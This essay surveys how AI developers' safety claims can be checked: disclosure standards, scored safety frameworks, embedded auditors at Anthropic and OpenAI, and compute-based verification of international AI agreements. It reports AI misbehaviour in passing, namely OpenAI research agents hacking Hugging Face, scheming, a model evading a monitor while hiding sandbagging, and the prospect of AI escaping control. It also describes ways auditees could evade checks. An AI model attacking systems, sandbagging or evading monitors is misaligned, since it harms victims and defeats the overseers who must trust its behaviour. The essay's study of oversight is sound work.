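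Openness also affects which developers get caught. Anyone could download Llama 4 Maverick and compare it with the version on the leaderboard. If Meta had kept the weights private, it could have served the same model in both places or given outsiders much less to compare. A secretive developer may therefore have few publicly known failures only because outsiders couldn't check its claims.

The Hugging Face attack became public because it had an outside victim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI found no evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might not have known there was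 anything to investigate.

### How much developers publish for others to check

Outsiders could check more claims if developers described their tests better. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It asks a developer to state, among other things:

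- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active
- how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is
- what result would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability
- whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant

The first two items would have helped readers of the Llama 4 and o3 announcements. For details that could help a criminal, the standard suggests that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could fill in every item and still have run a poor test or invented the results. But a detailed report contains more statements that an outsider could show to be false, as with the missile declarations under the INF Treaty.

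Reports from 2026 meet parts of the standard. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra explains how it counted refusals in the virology test, and SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra lists which safeguards were active in each variant. But Mowshowitz could not tell what score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion about the biological risk from Mythos 5.2, and the fourth item on the list calls for that sort of information.

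Safety frameworks are harder still to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would have scored 54%.

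| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including audit and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying each other. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which would at least have someone outside the safety team check whether the company had kept its promises. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

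Vague wording also makes the frameworks hard to check. Many companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and no evidence could show that a company had broken such a promise. Vague wording may also reduce a company's legal risk. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

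Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that assigning scores involves judgment. They scored whether a commitment was in the document, not whether it was a good one or whether the company kept it, so a company with a high score might still behave worse than one with a low score. The frameworks they scored also date from before some developers let outside auditors work inside the company, where they can compare what it does with what it has promised.

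## Auditors working inside AI companies

Checking whether an AI company has kept the promises in its public safety framework usually requires access to its records and staff. Outside testers rarely had that access before 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers usually reached a model through an API and never saw the systems around it. Some developers have since let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access to systems and records as an employee. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers have worked with on-site inspectors for much longer.

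### What an audit adds to an outside test

An audit is a systematic examination of a developer's systems, records and practices by an independent party. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors check a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. The auditors would examine the company's models, how it uses its computers, and who makes its decisions.

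If a company claims that its model scores under 20% on a 100-task hacking test, an outside tester could run the tasks again. An auditor inside the company could also read the logs of earlier runs, ask the testers whether they believed the score, and find out whether a manager had overruled anyone who wanted to delay the release. If the company couldn't say what some of its computers had been doing, the auditor would have to consider whether it kept poor records or was hiding a training run. If the company withheld something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

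Many of the people who make this case would benefit if it succeeded. Miles Brundage heads AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that took part in the Gemini trial. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess AI companies.

### How a correct audit can mislead

An auditor may describe one system accurately and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it represented the whole.

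An audit that examines only a developer's most visible system can be accurate but misleading. Developers also run research models, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An auditor could truthfully report that the main chatbot is well controlled while an agent inside the company has far too much access to its servers. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an internal research model, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about tests of finished models, and adds that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model.

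An audit can also go out of date, for instance when the company relaxes a filter. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may help with it when software splits the work across several chats. A company may also guard its public service closely but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

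### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their readiness dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
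| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs and training data, compute records, staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult, perhaps possible by early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible, perhaps possible by late 2027 |

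An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. But the auditor mostly takes the company's word for everything else, and could miss an undisclosed system, deliberate concealment, or an ability that takes skill to elicit.

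At AAL-2, auditors gather most of their own evidence. They check that the model they are examining is the deployed one, and they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests. They might conclude that they had reproduced the company's results and that it had followed its own release procedure. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though how reliably depends on the sample. If a company had misreported 4 of its 40 test results, an auditor who repeated 10 tests at random would include at least one of the false results about 70% of the time. If it had misreported only the one result that mattered, the chance would be 25%. AAL-2 auditors also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

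AAL-3 auditors can examine anything and monitor the company continuously. They might report that they had seen every major training run and that the compute records ruled out any undisclosed run above an agreed size. They would detect most concealment unless the company had compromised the monitoring equipment or colluded with others. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

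AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. The paper calls it "treaty-grade" and suggests it might one day help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with basic safety standards. Auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, visit without warning, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported unaccounted-for computing. Several teams, chosen independently of one another, would check the same facts. The auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though a completely new method of evasion could still defeat them.

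The levels describe how much auditors can see and what they assume, but not how often they are right. In the sabotage experiment described earlier, human auditors did little better than chance even with each project's full record. An AAL-3 audit that unreliable should not be called "high assurance". Auditors could measure their error rates in auditing games, which would give readers a better reason to trust them than the length of their contract.

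### Testing the developer's own claims

Auditors with broad access still have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that they start with the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The developer then has to commit to falsifiable claims, and the auditors can report which they confirmed, refuted or could not settle.

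Apollo concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer
- strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so
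- the model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally
- people or monitors would notice if the model were reasoning about subversion

One transcript could refute the claim about internal use, but confirming it would require monitoring everything the model did inside the company. The claim about noticing subversive reasoning would also have to be true, since an unreliable monitor could produce logs that show no problems even if the model was subversive. That claim therefore deserves the most scrutiny, especially since GPT-6 Astra mostly evaded such a monitor when OpenAI told it to hide its sandbagging.

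### Examining the training run as well

A developer's claim about what training rewarded is hard to check from the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model could pass every final test if it chose carefully when to misbehave and evaluators could not follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might show scheming that the finished model conceals. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks this is likely enough to justify looking.

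Evaluators could first give the same tests to a series of checkpoints, to see whether a tendency such as an interest in gaining power appears midway through training and later no longer shows. If they also had the training data, they could investigate the cause. If the model had learned to scheme from one faulty dataset, the developer could remove that dataset. A tendency that hundreds of training tasks had each rewarded slightly would be much harder to fix.

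Apollo also wants evaluators to review the developer's decisions during the run. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. This may solve the problem, or it may teach the model to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Each correction could be sensible, but after enough of them nobody could rely on the written reasoning as evidence. A log of what staff saw and how they responded would at least let an outsider count the corrections, though nobody yet knows how many it takes to make the reasoning unreliable.

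The auditing games offer some support for this approach, since training data sometimes exposed planted faults that other methods missed. Evaluators could also work during training, so they need not delay a release. But as Apollo acknowledges, nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so evaluators would not be sure what to test for even with perfect access. They cannot easily learn what to look for without access, and developers are reluctant to give access to people who have no proven method. Apollo suggests practising on old training runs, or on the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Apollo says it intends to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in developers accepting the idea.

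### The arrangements of late 2026

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access.

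Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the terms of these arrangements. The placements in its last column are an interpretation of those terms, not official ratings.

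| Assessor | Access | Publication and redaction | Payment | Closest assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto reports, but can require redactions in set categories | Unclear | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence | Unclear | AAL-2 on one subject |
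| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Unclear | AAL-2 for one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations | Public report, but nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | None, though OpenAI pays for computing | AAL-1, with some deeper access |
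| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings | Unclear | Closer to research support than an audit |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of the five. Anthropic compares it to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which requires several accredited auditors, a body that reads the unredacted reports, and funding from outside the company.

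### What METR could say about Anthropic

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed a claim by Anthropic about the risks of using AI to speed up its own research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data, so its partial disagreement carries more weight than an outsider's would.

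Readers have few ways to check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For both reports, it had the right to redact anything not already public, which is broader than the fixed categories it had announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which depended on redacted evidence. It noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

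A reader of these reports has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable finding and has shown that it will publish an unfavourable one. But another expert would need the same access to check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

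Auditors embedded in an AI company can still face strict limits on talking to its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could see the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. She values interviews because employees point out things that outsiders have missed.

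Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do allow Apollo to reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken, but combined with the approved list, it makes the pilot a poor channel for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

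OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees before the announcement, so he may have a grievance, but he also knew firsthand what the earlier investigators had needed.

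Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support both judgments. Each assessor has a subject that OpenAI agreed to in advance, whereas an employee working on risk could follow a problem from one team to another.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that, under this approach, companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies get powers to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One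 of them has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar rules. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California's law in its audit requirements. Charnock and colleagues report that SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. The value of these audits will depend partly on how precise developers' promises in those frameworks are.

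Another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed a larger role for private auditors. Under the version state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would designate independent bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits over injury or damage. That protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to prefer the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on how well the state supervised the certifiers.

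In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The commitment covers evaluations of models, so a developer could meet it with something close to AAL-1, without giving evaluators access to its internal records.

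The companies that signed the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and have until 31 December to hire them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling this pledge. Because the pledge allows evaluators as an alternative to auditors, a company could keep it by commissioning a few weeks of model testing. Even if every signatory had hired an auditor or evaluator by January, that would reveal little about how closely any of them had been examined.

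### Who pays

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to offend it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and earn their income from a range of clients. At AAL-3 and above, they would not let the audited company pay. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow payment as long as it did not depend on the findings. The letter also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, METR and AVERI, so they are partly asking for better terms for themselves.

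Transluce avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment from OpenAI, but it still depends on the company for access. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, which OpenAI could decline to host. A similar concern about future invitations influenced parts of the report on the Hugging Face attack, as its investigators admitted. A fund that all developers paid into, and that an independent body distributed, would keep an auditor's findings from affecting its next fee. But a developer could still refuse to invite the auditor back because of its findings, unless the auditor had a right of access in law or in a long contract.

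Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may be useful to OpenAI's researchers, but this history makes it harder to treat the company as an independent source on whether OpenAI's claims are true. Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, so Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the team that evaluates it.

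### Who chooses and accredits the auditors

A company that selects its own auditors can influence the result without interfering in any audit. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, and their errors are independent. If the company could read all three reports privately and publish only the most favourable, it would have a clean report to publish about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). If all three had to publish, they would all miss the fault less than 1% of the time.

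OpenAI chose its four assessors, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. It can therefore screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before showing people its unreleased models. OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic, and outsiders would have difficulty telling why someone was excluded.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to decide who is qualified, and a separate "auditor of auditors" to supervise the work. Their model is the US board that sets standards for firms that audit public companies and can penalise those that fall short. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for easier terms, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. The main difficulty is that few people yet know how to do this work. Strict entry rules would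 shrink a small field further, while loose ones could turn audits into box-ticking, a danger Brundage and colleagues also identify.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This could start sooner. OpenAI has admitted several organisations but gave them different subjects, so readers will rarely be able to check one report against another. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can compare the two companies better than almost anyone, but if it overlooks a kind of problem, it will do so in its audits of both.

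### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to limit access, because an auditor who understands how a company trained its model knows something rivals would pay for. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that can be stated in a sentence, such as a better algorithm. A company can protect the first kind by keeping the data on its own machines and limiting how much an auditor can copy. It has to rely on contracts to protect the second kind, because no technical control can make an auditor forget an algorithm.

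Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies could supervise on-site evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Firms in other industries handle confidential information under comparable rules. Financial auditors routinely see information that could move a share price, and some chip factories make chips for clients who compete with each other.

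These precautions make it safer for an auditor to see the evidence, but they do not help the public see it, which was the shortcoming of METR's November reports. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority can compare the public report with the original. However, the committee belongs to the organisation that oversees OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would also send full reports to regulators in some cases. A regulator, unlike readers of the public version, could then check whether a company had redacted a trade secret or something merely embarrassing.

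Developers also want time to fix problems before findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period. When the problem is a security hole, the delay protects the public, because criminals might exploit a published hole before OpenAI closed it. The delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a published safety claim was false, because customers may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

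### Audits as cover

The more serious criticism is that companies could use audits to look safe without changing much. A company can announce that four independent organisations are examining it, and few people will read far enough to learn that one of them is studying a single training run. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate", and in practice the companies have mostly decided what is appropriate.

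The record so far is better than this charge implies. METR's first pilot found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had missed, and in its November review METR disputed part of Anthropic's account. This suggests that Anthropic wanted more than a flattering quotation. The contracts also allow assessors to describe their own limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

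Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens and Apollo's report says so prominently, the pilot will have given OpenAI rather little protection from criticism. The risk is greater with an assessor that cannot or will not disclose the limits on its work, because readers would then take its silence about the rest of the company as approval.

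## How an international AI agreement could be checked

METR and Apollo Research can work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. States that agreed to limit AI would need checks that don't depend on an invitation, and the inspectors might come from a hostile country. No such agreement exists for frontier AI, but researchers have designed rules and monitoring equipment and written a complete draft treaty.

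### Turning a goal into a rule

Inspectors could not directly check whether either of two governments was secretly building a dangerous AI system, because there is no agreed measure of danger. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, uses a more precise rule as a test case. Under this rule, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and could carry it out only while monitors watched.

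Negotiators would still have to close loopholes. A developer could stop training just below the limit on computation, save the weights, and continue the next day under the label of a new run, so the rule should count all the computation that went into a set of weights. It might also have to count the computation used by any other model to generate the training data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns goals into specific rules. A promise to test for security risks becomes a duty to evaluate a model at regular intervals of training compute. A promise to halt work on a dangerous model becomes a ban on training it further or deploying it widely. To check any of these rules, inspectors need to know which models, data and code ran on a country's large collections of chips. Baker and colleagues warn that if negotiators choose the wrong rule, the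 danger could remain even when a state fully complies.

### Why most designs count computation

Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can't set an upper limit on what it can do. Operations are easier to count. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that. Then 10,000 chips perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and they reach the limit in

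10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. The table adds a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
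| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A state would have to hide 10,000 chips for most of a year, or 100,000 for a month, to break the higher limit in secret. It could break the lower limit by hiding 1,000 chips for a month.

AI chips are specialised, and few factories can make the best ones, so they are easier to track than the alternatives Baker and colleagues considered, such as electricity and algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimated in 2025 that one company, TSMC, made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A tracking system could start with TSMC, although it would also have to cover the domestic chip industry that China is building.

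### Four checks, and the weakest one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would not need to inspect universities or home computers, but they would also miss a small group running a dangerous model on a few machines.

Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, and that the models and data involved complied with the rules. They would also have to confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the declarations included every large collection of chips.

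A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If the four checks would catch a violation 90%, 85%, 80% and 30% of the time, a well-informed cheat has about a 30% chance of being caught, and raising the 90% to 99% would not change that. A cheat might also commit several small violations, one under each check, that together exceed the overall limit, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall limit.

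### Declaring chips and recording their work

Each state would first declare where its large collections of AI chips are and who owns them. The owners would then declare what the chips were used for, including the weights, data and code for each project. The list of sites is less sensitive than the records of use, and is much like the lists of missile bases that the superpowers exchanged. The records of use contain a company's most valuable secrets, so software would have to check them without showing them to a foreign inspector.

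Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site today, but some owners would have a reason not to declare all their chips. If a Chinese company had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls, declaring them would mean admitting the breach to the US government. An agreement might need to include an amnesty for such chips for the first declaration to be accurate.

Chips could record their own work. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version, and that software can log what the chip does and sign the log. Firms including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the existing ones. China would also have to believe that Nvidia chips had no back door for the American government, and the United States would need the same assurance about Huawei chips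 and the Chinese government. Researchers do not yet have a good way to compare a finished chip with its published design.

The alternative is a network tap, a separate device that copies the data passing between chips. Both sides could examine the tap, and owners could add some versions to chips they already have. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the company amodo, describes a pilot system that uses taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats their computations. amodo builds this equipment, so it would benefit if governments wanted it. The pilot is also much smaller than a site with 100,000 chips. A tap could miss work that stays inside a single chip, though a frontier training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. As of 2025, the harder problem was showing from the intercepted data that a cluster had run the declared work and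 nothing else.

### Re-running a sample

A signed log can still contain false entries. Inspectors would therefore pick pieces of the declared work at random and repeat them on equipment that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose hardware in each data centre together with a shared data centre that both states have verified. The UN board has a similar idea, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

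The shared site could be fairly small. Repeating 1% of the work from a site with 100,000 chips would take about 1,000 chips of the same kind. If 5% of the logged pieces of work were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false piece about 95% of the time. The shared site's output could also be small enough to protect secrets. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion two-byte weights contains 16 trillion bits.

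Researchers have tested replay on small models in work on proof of training, but they have not used it to check a rival state's frontier training run. Someone could design data or code that passes a partial re-run while hiding what the full run did, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. Inspectors also learn nothing about work the owner never logged, however many pieces of the run they repeat.

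### Accounting for the chips' remaining time

To find unlogged work, inspectors would compare the declared computation with what the chips could have done in the same period. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips declares a year's work and says that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed. If the chips can average 40%, the company could finish the declared work with about 91 days to spare, and an unlogged run of 10²⁶ operations would take only 29 days. Inspectors would not find that run by repeating parts of the declared work, because that work was genuine and would match the log.

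Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how efficiently the chips can do a given job. They could also use power meters, since busy chips draw more electricity. A meter shows that the chips were working, but the UN board notes that it can't show what they were computing.

The meter's accuracy matters more under a strict limit. If the measurements at a site with 100,000 chips could be wrong by 5%, the owner might hide the work of 5,000 of them. Those chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations but less than six days to reach 10²⁴.

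### Looking for undeclared sites

A secret data centre has no taps or meters to monitor it, so inspectors need other ways to find it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres by the access they require. Some are national technical means, and the others need the suspected state's permission or special rules for chips.

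Satellites can photograph a building site, a new power line or a large cooling plant. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. A secret site with 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement to stronger methods.

Intelligence agencies could track chip shipments, intercept messages and recruit people who work on a project. Governments already do this, but an agency that finds a site may not want to reveal how it knows, which makes it harder to convince others.

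Whistleblowing needs no new technology either. If 200 people know about a secret site, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The true figures could be much lower, because a government would choose its most loyal staff and might threaten their families. Baker and colleagues also suggest regular staff interviews, possibly aided by better lie detection, though they warn that governments could abuse it.

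A developer might build nothing and instead rent chips in a country outside the agreement. The UN board describes a system in which developers give notice of a large training run, and chip rental companies confirm the notice before providing the chips. This would work only if every country with enough chips for such a run took part.

| Part of the design | State of readiness | What it could miss |
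|---|---|---|
| Declarations and counting chips | Possible now | Sites left off the list |
| Security features in chips | On sale, but probably not safe against a state | Tampering, or a back door from the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Pilot on one rack | Work inside a single chip |
| Re-running samples on trusted equipment | Research demonstrations | Faked data, and work missing from the log |
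| Power meters | Meters exist, but not the method for interpreting them | Small runs within the margin of error |
| Satellites and intelligence agencies | In use for other purposes | Small or well-disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Projects with few, loyal staff |

Using several of these methods together can catch violations that one alone would miss. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch about 88%. But the methods are not always independent. A government that bribed the technicians who install the taps might also get them to tamper with the power meters.

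Inspectors would often find something odd that fell short of proving a violation, such as a meter that failed for a weekend. Baker and colleagues propose asking for an explanation first, then investigating, then demanding closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the site. Inspectors might also have to find out who was responsible. A company can break the rules without its government's knowledge, so an agreement could require governments to report violations they ought to have noticed, and treat failure to report as a sign of complicity.

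### When less computation buys the same ability

A limit on computation makes sense only if computation is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year. If it takes 10²⁶ operations today, it will take about 10²⁵ in two years and just over 10²⁴ in four. By then 10,000 chips could produce the model in less than four days, and the original limit would not apply to it.

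Recent progress makes this objection stronger. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post with its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, here the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a model and its training run, would have suggested a slowdown. Lower loss doesn't reliably predict improvement in any particular ability, and part of the gain may have come from larger runs. But negotiators who had set a limit in 2025 based on the earlier trend would have good reason to reopen it. OpenAI also wrote in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

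Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can keep an ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before the abilities spread to everyone with a few chips. This is a good reply where a defence exists. For example, if a model can find security flaws, software companies can use it to repair them before others can exploit them. The reply is less convincing to someone who thinks the first sufficiently capable system might escape human control, because there would be no later chance to defend against it.

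Negotiators could also lower the limit as methods improve. But a limit that fell by two-thirds a year would soon cover ordinary companies and universities, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites. Baker and colleagues mention slowing chip production, which they call costly, and perhaps restricting algorithm experiments that use a lot of computing.

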